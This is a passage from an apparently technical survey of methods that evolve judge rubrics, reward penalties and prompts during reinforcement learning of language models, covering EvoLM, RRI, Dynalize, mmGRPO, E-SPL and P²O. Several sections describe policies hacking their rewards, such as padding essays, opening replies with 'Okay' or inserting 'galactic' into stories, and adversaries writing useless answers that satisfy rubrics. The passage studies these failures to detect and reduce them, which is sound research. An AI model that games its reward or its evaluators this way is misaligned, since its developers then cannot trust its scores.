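RaR-Medicine is another medical benchmark, MT-Bench tests general conversation, and FollowBench measures how often a response satisfies every constraint in an instruction. Without the physicians' rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench but became much worse than the original model on the other three. The physicians' rubrics therefore seem to help on tasks outside the training data, but they were not enough on their own, since keeping them fixed led to similar losses. With Qwen3-8B, the full method's lead over the fixed rubrics on HealthBench was smaller (42.27% to 38.33%). DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would still have scored well.

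*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses no human criteria or labels. A single Qwen3-8B model serves as both policy and rubric generator, with a different prompt for each role. Training alternates between the two roles every 50 steps, while a smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B, stays frozen. The generator learns to write rubrics that lead this judge to score the better of two responses higher.

Let $J(x,c,y)$ be the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for response $y$ to query $x$ under rubric $c$. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the generator's reward is

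$$0.7\,\big[\,J(x,c,y^+) - J(x,c,y^-)\,\big] + 0.3\,F(c)$$

$F(c)$ is 1 if the judge can read the rubric's format and 0 otherwise. A readable rubric earns 0.51 if the judge uses it to score the right response 0.8 and the wrong one 0.5. If the two scores are swapped, it earns 0.09.

The policy generates the pairs in three ways. The first pairs a current response with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and treats the current one as better. In the second, the policy reads a response, guesses which question it answers, and then answers the guessed question. The new answer is treated as the worse response to the original question. The third pairs an answer the policy wrote with a rubric and one it wrote without.

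An earlier version of the work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, also tests sequential training. The rubric generator trains first, with the policy frozen, and then stays frozen while the policy trains, so the search for a rubric writer is separate from policy training. Sequential training averaged 68.4 to 68.7 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 69.5 for training both together and 66.7 for rubrics from GPT-4.1. Most of the gain over GPT-4.1 therefore came without feedback from the changing policy. The remaining 0.8 to 1.1 points may not be due to timing alone, because sequential training can't use pairs of earlier and later responses.

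Those pairs are also the weak point of the method, because the assumption that later responses are better fails once the policy has started to hack the reward. Suppose the essay policy begins to pad its essays halfway through training. The padded essay is the later one, so the generator gets a higher reward for criteria that favour it, and those criteria then encourage more padding. The guessed-question pairs offer some protection, since they reward criteria that keep a response on topic.

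The benchmark results provide little evidence about this danger. Eleven of the twelve benchmarks have answers or constraints that a program can check, including mathematics, code and factual questions, and only one covers open-ended responses. The results do show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons can be a poor predictor of how useful it is for training. Skywork-RM-V2, a conventional reward model, ranked responses correctly 86.4% of the time on one such test, but the policy trained with it averaged only 59.7 on the twelve benchmarks. *EvoLM* averaged 69.3, and training with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B gave an average of 67.5.

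The judge could be very small: in the earlier version, training with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge produced a policy that averaged 70.0. The trained rubrics contain the expected intermediate results, so the judge only has to look for them in the response. But this means the rubric generator has to solve the problem correctly. If it gets an intermediate value wrong, the judge will mark down correct responses.

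### Trying to cheat the rubric

Dai and colleagues look for loopholes before the policy trains on a rubric. Their system, Recursive Reward Improvement (RRI), has no training data and starts from a general description of the target benchmark, such as HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks written by physicians. A language model called the proposer invents a request from a clinician, retrieves relevant medical passages and writes a rubric based on them. The rubric then goes through the following process:

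1. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
2. The judge scores both. If the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, the rubric goes straight into training.
3. Otherwise, the model proposes new criteria. A positive criterion survives only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one doesn't, and a negative criterion only if the reverse is true. The proposer then rewrites the task and rubric.
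4. The adversary attacks again, and the system adopts the rewrite only if the useless answer's lead has shrunk. After at most two rounds of repair, the task enters training even if the adversary still wins.

In the essay task, a rubric might award points for mentioning a counterargument. The adversary could write "Some people disagree" to earn them. A repaired rubric might require the essay to state the strongest objection and answer it. The adversarial test, unlike one based on spread, checks that a criterion favours the better response, provided the honest answer is better.

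RRI also changes how the proposer writes later rubrics. After each training step, another model reads graded answers from the current policy and the loopholes and repairs found so far, then rewrites the guidance in the proposer's prompts. This is a coupled prompt search, but the optimised prompts are used to generate the judge's criteria and the training tasks rather than given directly to the judge.

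In ablations, the 9B policy scored 0.424 on HealthBench Professional with fixed generation prompts, 0.506 with evolving prompts but no adversary, and 0.533 with both. Evolving the prompts contributed 8.2 points of the 10.9-point gain, and adding the adversary contributed the other 2.7. At 27B, the full method gained 12.4 points over fixed prompts. The method doesn't need a stronger teacher to produce a large gain, since the 9B policy still gained 10.3 points when a frozen copy of its starting model filled every other role.

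The adversary attacks a rubric before the policy has seen it, so it tries to predict the policy's behaviour. The adversary's weights stay frozen, so a developer could run the same attacks on a fixed set of tasks before training began. The evolving prompts change in response to the current policy and account for the larger share of the improvement. But they change the tasks as well as the rubrics, so the 8.2 points can't all be attributed to updating the judge's criteria.

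Some of the gain may also come from imitating the benchmark, because the model that rewrites the prompts receives the benchmark's scoring formula and statistics comparing the generated tasks with the benchmark's own, such as the number of criteria per task. Results on other benchmarks suggest that imitation isn't the whole explanation. After training for HealthBench Professional, the 27B policy improved on its starting model by 6.6 points on a set of legal and financial tasks, compared with 1.2 points after training with fixed prompts. On a set of report-writing tasks in science and business, the gains were 8.0 and 4.7 points, respectively.

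The improvement also varied widely between tasks. Scores on medical writing tasks, such as discharge summaries, rose from 0.199 to 0.590 at 9B, while scores on consultation and research tasks rose by only half a point each. Dai and colleagues explain that medical documents like these have a fixed form, and that an unrepaired rubric tends to reward form rather than content.

One example concerns an 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls. The original rubric gave high marks to answers that miscounted a standard score for stroke risk and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without justification. After repairs made the rubric check both points, the policy's average reward on the task fell from 0.94 to 0.48. Across tasks, repairs that the system adopted reduced the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. After the first repair during training,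 however, the adversary found another loophole in 247 of 293 cases.

Dai and colleagues also collected 12,147 cases from training in which a model comparing answers without the rubric chose a lower-scoring answer over the policy's highest-scoring one. In a third of the cases, the highest-scoring answer contained false or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. Loosely worded criteria accounted for 29% of cases, and 14% involved a rubric that was wrong, out of date or too narrow. Missing positive criteria accounted for at most 1%. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that fixed medical rubrics gave little weight to errors.

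The repairs had a different emphasis, since about four fifths of the criteria they added were positive. Deliberately useless answers mainly leave things out, whereas a policy in training more often makes false claims. The adversary may therefore be an imperfect guide to the loopholes a real policy will exploit. Alternatively, the repairs may already have covered most omissions, so that mainly false claims still go unpenalised.

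In the same 9B setting, Dai and colleagues' own implementation of EvoRubrics scored 0.493, compared with 0.533 for RRI. They didn't tune the settings of any method, and EvoRubrics relies on a reference rubric, which RRI is meant to do without. RRI's reward isn't anchored to human judgment. Physicians' criteria are used only in the final test, and during training the only check on what makes a good answer is a language model's honest attempt to write one.

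### Penalties on a human-preference reward model

The methods so far replace the learned reward model of ordinary RLHF with a judge and a rubric. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a reward model trained on human preferences and correct it during training. With their method, Dynalize, the reward at step $t$ is

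$$r_t(x,y) = R_\phi(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

$R_\phi$ is the fixed reward model and $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list of penalties. A judge sets $h_j$ to 1 if the response shows the behaviour that penalty $j$ describes, and to 0 otherwise. For example, a response with a reward-model score of 1.4 that triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, which is lower than the score of an unpenalised response with 0.9.

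Every five steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and the current penalties. It looks for undesirable patterns in responses that training is about to make more likely, and it can add one penalty at a time. The pattern must appear in rollouts for at least two different queries, and the new penalty must not duplicate an existing one. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

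Baldo and colleagues compared this with training on the reward model alone, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy trained for 200 steps. The reward model was based on psychologists' preferences for clinical counselling and on readers' preferences between stories for creative writing. MindEval is an outside benchmark for counselling, and EQ-Bench is one for creative writing.

| | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
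|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward model alone** | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| **Dynalize** | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising after the benchmark scores had begun to fall. Dynalize reduced this decline but did not remove it. Its final scores were still higher than the best scores from the reward-model-only run, so stopping that run at its best checkpoint would not have matched Dynalize. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded MindEval in this comparison, but Dynalize kept its lead when Kimi-K3 did the grading.

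The habits could be harmless in a single response. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60% with the reward model alone. Under Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty for beginning with "Okay" took effect. In creative writing without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the user had asked for.

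These examples show that Dynalize reacts to hacking but can't prevent it, a limitation that Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. It must also react while some of the policy's responses still lack the habit it penalises. If all 16 replies to a query begin with "Okay", for example, the penalty lowers their rewards equally and has no effect.

Human preferences remain the main source of the reward, so this method is the closest of the group to ordinary RLHF. But no person approves the penalties, and nobody can tell from the reward model whether a penalised habit is a loophole or something the human raters valued. As intended, Dynalize's policies scored lower on the reward model than policies trained on that model alone. The evidence that the lower scores were worth accepting comes from the outside benchmarks, which language models grade.

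Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They took rollouts from training and paired responses that triggered no penalties with responses that did, then added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 human comparisons. The retrained model was about as accurate as the old one on a test set, and a new policy still learned to hack it, mostly in different ways. The preferred response in each new pair was chosen using the penalties rather than human judgment, so fresh human comparisons might still help more.

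The experiments compare evolving penalties with no penalties. As with MPO, no run uses the final penalties unchanged from the start, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on timing. With the same reward model, a run on longer conversations produced some of the same penalties as the original run, so an old list might be a useful starting point for a new run. After the reward model was retrained, the policy exploited mostly different habits, which the old list would have missed.

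## Optimising instructions first and training weights afterwards

A fixed judge prompt goes out of date because the policy learns to satisfy it. A fixed policy instruction is less likely to go out of date because training improves the policy's responses under that instruction. A developer can search for a good instruction on the untrained policy, fix it, and then train the weights using it. Because the search ends before the weights begin to change, all its scores come from the same policy and training never pauses for it. This order avoids both conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found between prompt search and online training.

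The evidence for it comes mostly from tasks with known answers, not from preference training.

### From BetterTogether to mmGRPO

*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced BetterTogether, a sequence of optimisation steps for language-model programs. These programs call a model several times to complete one task and use a different prompt for each kind of call. A fact-checking program, for example, might use one prompt to write search queries and another to take notes on the results. BetterTogether optimises the prompts, fine-tunes the weights, and then optimises the prompts again for the new weights. A developer can leave out any of these steps.

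The fine-tuning was originally offline. The program ran on the training examples with its optimised prompts, and the model then trained on the runs that ended in a correct answer. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) replaced this step with mmGRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning.

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, but a program produces a chain of responses. mmGRPO runs the program 12 times on each input and scores only the final output. It groups the model calls by type and position, so the first search queries from all 12 runs form one group and the second search queries form another. Every call receives its run's final score as its reward, so even a useless query gets 0.9 if its run scores 0.9. From the second query on, the calls in a group may have different inputs, because each depends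 on what its own run has found.

Ziems and colleagues tested three programs. Banking77 sorts a bank customer's message into one of 77 categories with a single model call. PAPILLON removes private details from a request, sends the rest to a stronger outside model, and uses the reply to write an answer. HoVer searches Wikipedia in four rounds for the passages needed to check a claim, and is scored on the share it finds.

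For each program, a search method called MIPROv2 first chose the instructions and worked examples, which then stayed fixed for 750 training steps, or 36,000 runs of the program. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| | Plain prompt, no training | Prompt search only | mmGRPO only | Prompt search, then mmGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banking77, Llama 3.1 8B** | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| **Banking77, Qwen3 8B** | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
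| **PAPILLON, Llama 3.1 8B** | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| **PAPILLON, Qwen3 8B** | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| **HoVer, Llama 3.1 8B** | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| **HoVer, Qwen3 8B** | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| **Average** | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

On average, the combination scored 3.4 points higher than prompt search alone and 2.2 points higher than mmGRPO alone. The 5% gain over prompt search given in the paper's abstract is a percentage of the prompt search score. The combination beat prompt search in all six cases. It scored higher than mmGRPO in four cases, the same in one and lower in one.

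Searching first also added less than 4% to the computing time. The search took an average of 1.4 hours on one GPU, while mmGRPO took 18.7 hours on two. This is a strong practical reason for developers who are going to train anyway to search first.

PAPILLON is the closest of the three to preference training, because a language model judges both the quality of the answer and how much private information the program revealed. Searching for prompts before training raised the final score by 2.6 points for Llama and lowered it by 2.2 for Qwen3. Both differences are smaller than the combination's spread between seeds, which was 4 to 5 points. The spread was under 2 points with mmGRPO alone but 4 to 6 with prompt search alone, so the effect of an unlucky search probably persists after training.

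A better training method can also help more than searching for prompts first. Ziems and colleagues later used Qwen3 on HoVer to test a variant that groups whole runs instead of single calls. With a different loss and some tuning, it reached 75.3 without prompt search, compared with 71.5 in the table.

### Why training after the search can work

Ziems and colleagues suggest that optimised prompts help because online reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the first rollouts. Llama's results on HoVer fit this explanation, as training added only 0.7 points with the plain prompt but 4.9 with the optimised prompts.

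An example with GRPO shows how this could happen. Suppose each rollout either passes or fails, and the policy passes 2% of the time. With 12 rollouts per group, every rollout fails in 78% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. If a better prompt raises the pass rate to 10%, that share falls to 28%.

By the same calculation, a better prompt on an easy task improves the policy's initial score but leaves it less to learn from. If the prompt raises the pass rate from 90% to 98%, the share of groups in which every rollout passes rises from 28% to 78%. A higher initial score is therefore most useful when the policy rarely succeeds without help.

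Soylu and colleagues found an extreme case in Iris, a small task in which the model identifies a flower's species from its measurements. With the plain prompt, Llama 2 7B got none of the test questions right. It also answered too few training questions correctly to provide data for fine-tuning, so its weights could not be trained first. After prompt optimisation, it scored 56.7%.

The policy can also adapt to the instruction it trains with. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, turned five common prompting strategies, such as planning first or recalling relevant knowledge, into fixed instructions for reinforcement learning. Each trained model did better than its counterpart that used the same strategy only at inference. The largest average gain did not come from the usual instruction to reason step by step, so the choice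 of instruction still mattered after training. Their comparison does not show whether a search on the untrained model would have picked the best instruction.

Prompt optimisation and training partly teach the policy the same things. In one HoVer example, the untrained model with the plain prompt searched with a full sentence and found none of the three relevant documents. The optimised prompt led to a short list of keywords, which found two. The model trained without prompt search wrote a longer list of keywords and found all three. This overlap would explain why the average gain from combining the methods is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Prompt search alone added 3.7 points and mmGRPO alone added 4.9, a sum of 8.6, but together they added 7.1.

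### What happens to the prompt after training

In Ziems and colleagues' sequence, nobody tests the prompt again after training begins. Suppose the search on the untrained essay policy picks the instruction to outline both sides before taking a position. After training, the policy may do this without being told to, and an instruction about evidence might help more, but the developer would have to test that to find out.

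Scoring the other candidate prompts from the search on the final weights would be a check that takes little compute, but it would favour the prompt used in training, because the weights have adapted to it. It would also miss a prompt that would have led to better weights had the policy trained with it, as in the earlier two-by-two example.

The full BetterTogether sequence does optimise the prompts again after training. Soylu and colleagues tested it with offline fine-tuning on three models and three tasks: Iris, school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions that require several searches (HotPotQA). Optimising the prompts and then fine-tuning beat prompt optimisation alone in only three of the nine cases. Adding the second round of prompt optimisation improved the result in six of the nine.

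The largest improvements were on Iris. Mistral 7B scored 57.3% after the first search, 30.7% after fine-tuning and 52.7% after the second search, so the second search recovered most of what fine-tuning had lost. On GSM8K, the second search lowered the scores of all three models by up to one percentage point.

The Iris losses may be due to how the model was fine-tuned. Soylu and colleagues generated the training responses with the optimised prompts, but paired those responses with the plain prompts for training. The weights therefore could not adapt to the optimised prompts, whereas they do in mmGRPO. Iris also had only 50 test questions, so each question is worth two points.

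Repeating the search can help even without training. Averaged over all nine cases, two rounds of prompt optimisation with no fine-tuning scored 52.0%, slightly more than the full sequence's 51.8%. Some of the second search's benefit may therefore come from more searching rather than from fitting the prompt to the new weights.

*ClusterFewshot* (Bar Haim, Katz and Wolf, 2026) retested these sequences on the same tasks with two newer models and three prompt optimisers. Fine-tuning after the prompt search beat the search alone in only 4 of 18 cases. Searching again after fine-tuning raised the score in 9 cases, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 1. These drops are a further reason to keep the old prompt among the candidates.

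Both studies also tried the reverse order, fine-tuning first and then running a single prompt search. This did better than searching first in six of the eight cases that Soylu and colleagues could compare, and in 12 of 18 in the retest, possibly because the final prompt is then fitted to the final weights. However, many of the differences are small, and the results come from offline fine-tuning. Ziems and colleagues didn't test the reverse order with online reinforcement learning, where searching first has the added advantage of letting the weights adapt to the prompt.

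### Searching once the weights are final

Once the policy is trained, a developer can apply any method for frozen models to it. *RLPE* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train one model, the advisor, to write prompts for another. The advisor reads examples of the other model's responses, infers what goes wrong, and writes a new prompt or revises an existing one. It only needs to query the other model, whose weights stay fixed.

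The search must still score prompts the way the policy will be used. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) considers systems that sample several responses and return the best one or the most common answer. Suppose prompt A always gives a response worth 0.70, while prompt B gives one worth 0.90 half the time and 0.40 otherwise. For a single response, A is better, because B averages 0.65. If the system samples four responses and returns the best, B averages about 0.87 and A still gets 0.70. A search that scored single responses would wrongly choose A for this system, even though the weights had not changed.

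*Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, an older study by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), gives some evidence from preference training. They trained Llama 2 7B to rewrite users' requests, using about 14,000 requests that each came with a preferred and a rejected response. ChatGPT first compared the two responses and revised the request to ask for what had made the preferred one better. Llama 2 7B then learned to make such revisions without seeing any responses. For a question about banning cars from cities, the rewritten request might also ask for the main objections.

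Cheng and colleagues tested the rewriter on Vicuna, an open chat model, before and after preference training. For each version, GPT-4 compared responses to the rewritten requests with responses to the originals. The table gives the share of comparisons that responses to the rewritten requests won minus the share they lost, in percentage points.

| | Before preference training | After PPO | After DPO |
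|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna 7B** | 18.5 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| **Vicuna 13B** | 13.1 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The rewriter's advantage shrank after training in every case, but at least two thirds of it remained. This may be partly because the rewriter learned from many models' responses and was never fitted to Vicuna. The result therefore suggests that general improvements to a request can still help after preference training, but it is weaker evidence about an instruction tuned to one policy's mistakes.

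GPT-4 was the only judge for these figures, and some of the test data came from the same sources as the rewriter's training data. No independent study appears to have repeated the test on newer models, which may need less help with vague requests.

### How far prompt optimisation can fall short

If prompts can do this much, a developer might skip training altogether. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, derive a limit on how much reward this could cost. In their setup, a model called the prompter turns the user's request $x$ into a new request $x'$, and a frozen model $\pi_F$ answers it. They compare the result with $\pi^*$, the policy that RLHF would ideally produce from the same frozen model. Let $J$ be the average reward, $\rho^*$ the best prompter, and $\tilde\pi_{\rho^*}$ the frozen model combined with it. Then

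$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi_{\rho^*}) \;\le\; r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_F(\cdot \mid x))\big] + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_F(\cdot \mid x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_{\mathrm{sft}})\big]$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible reward. The three terms measure different things:

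- how far RLHF would move the policy from the frozen model, which no prompter can change;
- how much the frozen model's responses change when the original prompter, $\rho_{\mathrm{sft}}$, rewrites the request;
- how far optimisation has moved the prompter from $\rho_{\mathrm{sft}}$, multiplied by the strength $\lambda$ of its own KL penalty.

The result assumes that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and that both the RLHF policy and the prompter are exact solutions of their KL-penalised objectives. It also measures quality by the reward model alone, so a policy that hacks the reward would count as good.

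The bound is an upper limit, so the true shortfall may be much smaller. Suppose a good essay gets a reward of 1 and any other essay gets 0. The frozen model writes a good essay 30% of the time, or 90% of the time when the request asks for an outline first. The ideal RLHF policy also writes a good essay 90% of the time. If the original prompter adds the outline request 10% of the time and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best prompter adds it about 98% of the time. The average reward is then 0.887, which is 0.013 below that of the RLHF policy, while the bound allows a shortfall of about 0.45.

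But if no wording gets the frozen model above 50%, the shortfall is at least 0.40, and only training can remove it. A developer can't tell from the bound alone which of these situations applies. Trivedi and colleagues leave lower bounds on the shortfall to future work.

The experiments were small. Four combinations of prompter and frozen model each answered 100 requests from three preference datasets, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the frozen model alone. The version with the prompter won more often in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other. The average reward also rose but generally stayed below that of a model fine-tuned with RLHF.

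The first term of the bound also applies to a prompt search after training. If RLHF has already brought the frozen model close to $\pi^*$, that term is nearly zero, and skipping further training can reduce the reward only slightly. A new prompt can still help. The rewritten requests improved Vicuna's responses even after PPO, either because training had stopped short of the ideal policy or because GPT-4's evaluation reflected qualities that the reward model didn't capture.

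## Searching for instructions inside the training loop

A developer who searches for prompts before or after training can test each one on fixed weights. Two methods instead search while the policy trains. E-SPL, by Zhang and colleagues, evolves system prompts alongside the weights and keeps both. P²O, by Lu and colleagues, evolves templates for the problems that the policy keeps failing, then trains the policy to solve them without the templates. Both teams tested their methods only on tasks with checkable answers, and a preference judge would change how well each works.

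### One iteration of E-SPL

E-SPL starts from a single system prompt and gradually builds up a pool. In the mathematics runs, each iteration goes as follows:

1. Pick three system prompts from the pool.
2. Have the policy answer each of ten problems five times under each prompt.
3. Update the weights using these 150 rollouts.
4. Rank the three prompts by their average reward and adjust their ratings.
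5. Write a new prompt based on the best of the three and add it to the pool.

The weight update compares each rollout only with others for the same problem and prompt, so a good prompt doesn't inflate the advantages of the rollouts that used it. Suppose that on one problem the policy succeeds four times out of five under prompt P and once out of five under prompt Q. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, each success under P has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the single success under Q has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

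The ranking works because all the prompts in an iteration face the same problems with the same weights. Suppose Q always raises the success rate 0.04 above what P achieves, and a third prompt, R, raises it by 0.08. To keep the example small, only two prompts compete in each iteration:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iteration 1, easier problems** | 0.60 | 0.64 | – |
| **Iteration 2, harder problems** | – | 0.49 | 0.53 |

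Prompt P has a higher raw score (0.60) than prompt R (0.53), although R is the best of the three. The ranks give the right order. Q beat P and R beat Q, so R is probably better than P even though the two were never compared directly. The ranks also stay correct if a change in the weights helps all the prompts equally, but if training changes which prompt is better, old ranks go out of date too.

### Ratings that carry over between iterations

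E-SPL combines the ranks using TrueSkill, a rating system designed for games. Each prompt starts with an estimated skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. If one new prompt beats another, the winner's estimated skill rises to 29.4, the loser's falls to 20.6 and both uncertainties fall to 7.2. Unexpected results change the estimates more. If two prompts have estimated skills of 30 and 20, each with an uncertainty of 3, a win for the stronger prompt moves both estimates by about 0.2, while a win for the weaker one moves them by 2.4.

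E-SPL decides which prompts to use next by adding twice the uncertainty to each prompt's estimated skill. This favours prompts that have done well and prompts that have had little testing.

TrueSkill also increases a prompt's uncertainty slightly before each update, in case its skill has changed. With E-SPL's settings, this has little effect, since eight increases would raise an uncertainty of 3 to only 3.01. E-SPL protects against stale ratings mainly by selecting only from the ten newest prompts. Each iteration adds one prompt, or two about a fifth of the time, so a prompt leaves this group after about eight iterations. With three places per iteration, the average prompt competes only two or three times.

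Each prompt gets only 50 rollouts in an iteration, which is little evidence for choosing between prompts. If every rollout is as unpredictable as a coin toss, a prompt that is truly five percentage points better than another will rank above it only 69% of the time. The ratings can still be informative because a new prompt inherits its parent's rating, with some added uncertainty. Results therefore accumulate over successive edits, as long as each edit is small enough for the parent's results to remain relevant.

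### Writing the new prompts

E-SPL writes new prompts by mutation and crossover. For mutation, a frozen copy of the starting model reads rollouts from the best prompt of the iteration. It compares successes with failures on problems that the policy solved only some of the time under this prompt. It can propose up to two edits per problem, each adding or revising a rule. It then merges the proposals into one revised prompt, with each rule at most 32 words long.

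E-SPL performs crossover with probability 0.2 in each iteration. It shows the frozen model which prompt did best on each problem, and the model edits the best overall prompt to include rules that seem to explain the other prompts' successes.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the current policy to write the edits, but the results were consistently worse. Training makes the policy better at solving problems, but not necessarily at revising prompts. The frozen editor still responds to changes in the policy because it reads the latest rollouts.

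The mathematics prompts end up as lists of advice, such as testing small cases or using a particular technique for a certain kind of sum. Some of the advice is wrong. One rule for finding the largest integer that divides every value of a polynomial gives 12 for the product of four consecutive integers, but the correct answer is 24. The ranking penalises a mistake like this only if it makes the policy succeed less often, but a person can read the rule and correct it, which is not possible with a change in the weights.

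### How much E-SPL improves on RL

Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3.1 for mathematics and gpt-oss-120b for agentic search, in which the model answers questions by calling a search engine. For BeyondAIME, they trained on past AIME competition problems and tested on problems at least as hard. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Starting model | Prompt evolution only | RL only | RL only, three times the rollouts | E-SPL |
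|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2025** | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | – | 60.6 |
| **HMMT 2025** | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| **BeyondAIME** | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| **Agentic search** | – | 34.0 | 44.2 | – | 48.6 |

E-SPL beat both RL alone and prompt evolution alone on all four tests. Its largest and best-supported gain was on BeyondAIME, where the score rose from 38.8% to 45.1%. E-SPL used 15 rollouts per problem and ordinary GRPO used five, but giving GRPO 15 raised its score by only 0.4 points. Three E-SPL runs with different seeds averaged 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

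Most of the other results come from single runs on small tests. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain of 4.3 points is little more than one problem. The search test has 64 questions, and its gain of 4.4 points is about three questions. Evolving prompts first and training afterwards scored 58.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.6% for E-SPL. The gap is less than one problem, so this is weak evidence that the search has to run during training.

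Crossover may not contribute anything. E-SPL scored higher with crossover than with mutation alone on HMMT (52.7% vs. 51.6%), but lower on BeyondAIME (44.5% vs. 45.1%). The E-SPL column reports the higher score for each test, though both versions beat RL alone.

### P²O and the problems a policy keeps failing

P²O applies prompt search to problems where nearly every rollout fails, since GRPO learns least from these. It counts a problem as hard if at most one of its six rollouts succeeds. After each pass through the training data, it runs GEPA on the hard problems, setting aside 300 of them to choose between templates. It tests the templates with the current policy and uses either the policy's starting version or Kimi-K2 to revise them.

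The search usually ends with 15 to 25 templates. In the next epoch, each rollout on a hard problem uses one of them, and rollouts on the same problem can use different ones.

One hard problem was to find the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. Without a template, the policy put three spheres on a plane and the fourth on top, and answered $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41. With an evolved template that suggested placing objects at the corners of regular solids, such as a tetrahedron, it found the correct radius, $1 + \sqrt{6}/2$, or about 2.22.

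Lu and colleagues measured this effect after the first epoch. On 559 problems, all six rollouts without a template failed. Six new rollouts with templates produced at least one success on 202 of those problems. The policy would have solved some of these on a second try without templates, since a problem it solves 5% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one success in six attempts. A second set of rollouts without templates would have shown how many.

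### Training as if the template had been absent

P²O then uses context distillation to train the policy to produce these solutions without help. The policy samples a solution $\tilde y$ to problem $x$ with template $z$ in its input, but the weight update leaves the template out:

$$A(x,\tilde y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)$$

Ordinary training with a template would use $\pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid z, x)$, which makes the tetrahedron solution more likely when the template is present. Context distillation instead makes it more likely in response to the question alone. Without context distillation, the policy came to depend on its templates and did worse than plain GRPO.

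However, some words in a solution may be likely only because the template suggested them. The Context Ratio Mask leaves such words out of the update. For each token (a word or part of a word) $\tilde y_u$, it compares the probabilities without and with the template, given the preceding tokens $\tilde y_{<u}$:

$$\rho_u = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\tilde y_u \mid x,\, \tilde y_{<u})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\tilde y_u \mid z,\, x,\, \tilde y_{<u})}$$

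Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy before the update. P²O trains on a token only if its ratio lies between 0.01 and 10. If "symmetric" has a probability of 0.5 with the template and 0.1 without it, the ratio is 0.2 and the mask keeps the word. If "tetrahedron" has a probability of 0.6 with the template and 0.003 without it, the ratio is 0.005 and the mask removes the word.

This creates a trade-off, because the words with the lowest ratios may also carry the idea that the policy lacks. Lu and colleagues tested several ranges with Qwen3-8B. The default range averaged 64.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.3% without a mask. A much narrower range, 0.8 to 1.2, averaged 58.3%.

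The main argument for the mask is that a run without it, trained on the DeepScaler problems with templates by Kimi-K2, kept pace with the masked version for most of training and then collapsed near the end. Lu and colleagues attribute this to rare but extreme ratios whose effects built up over many updates. But they show the collapse in only one run, and they score each run at its best checkpoint on validation problems, so a late collapse would not necessarily lower the reported result. With the same training data and source of templates, Qwen3-4B scored 65.2% without the mask and 64.0% with it.

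Across four settings with Qwen3-4B, the mask made almost no difference on average. With Qwen3-8B, it added 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four. The mask appears more useful for the larger policy, and its best-documented benefit for the smaller one is preventing a late failure.

### Results at the same rollout budget

Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems from the DeepMath dataset raised its average across the six benchmarks from 45.9% to 54.8%. Training on the same problems using P²O with self-written templates raised it to 63.0%. The gap between the two methods was largest on AIME 2024, where GRPO reached 33.8% and P²O reached 55.3%.

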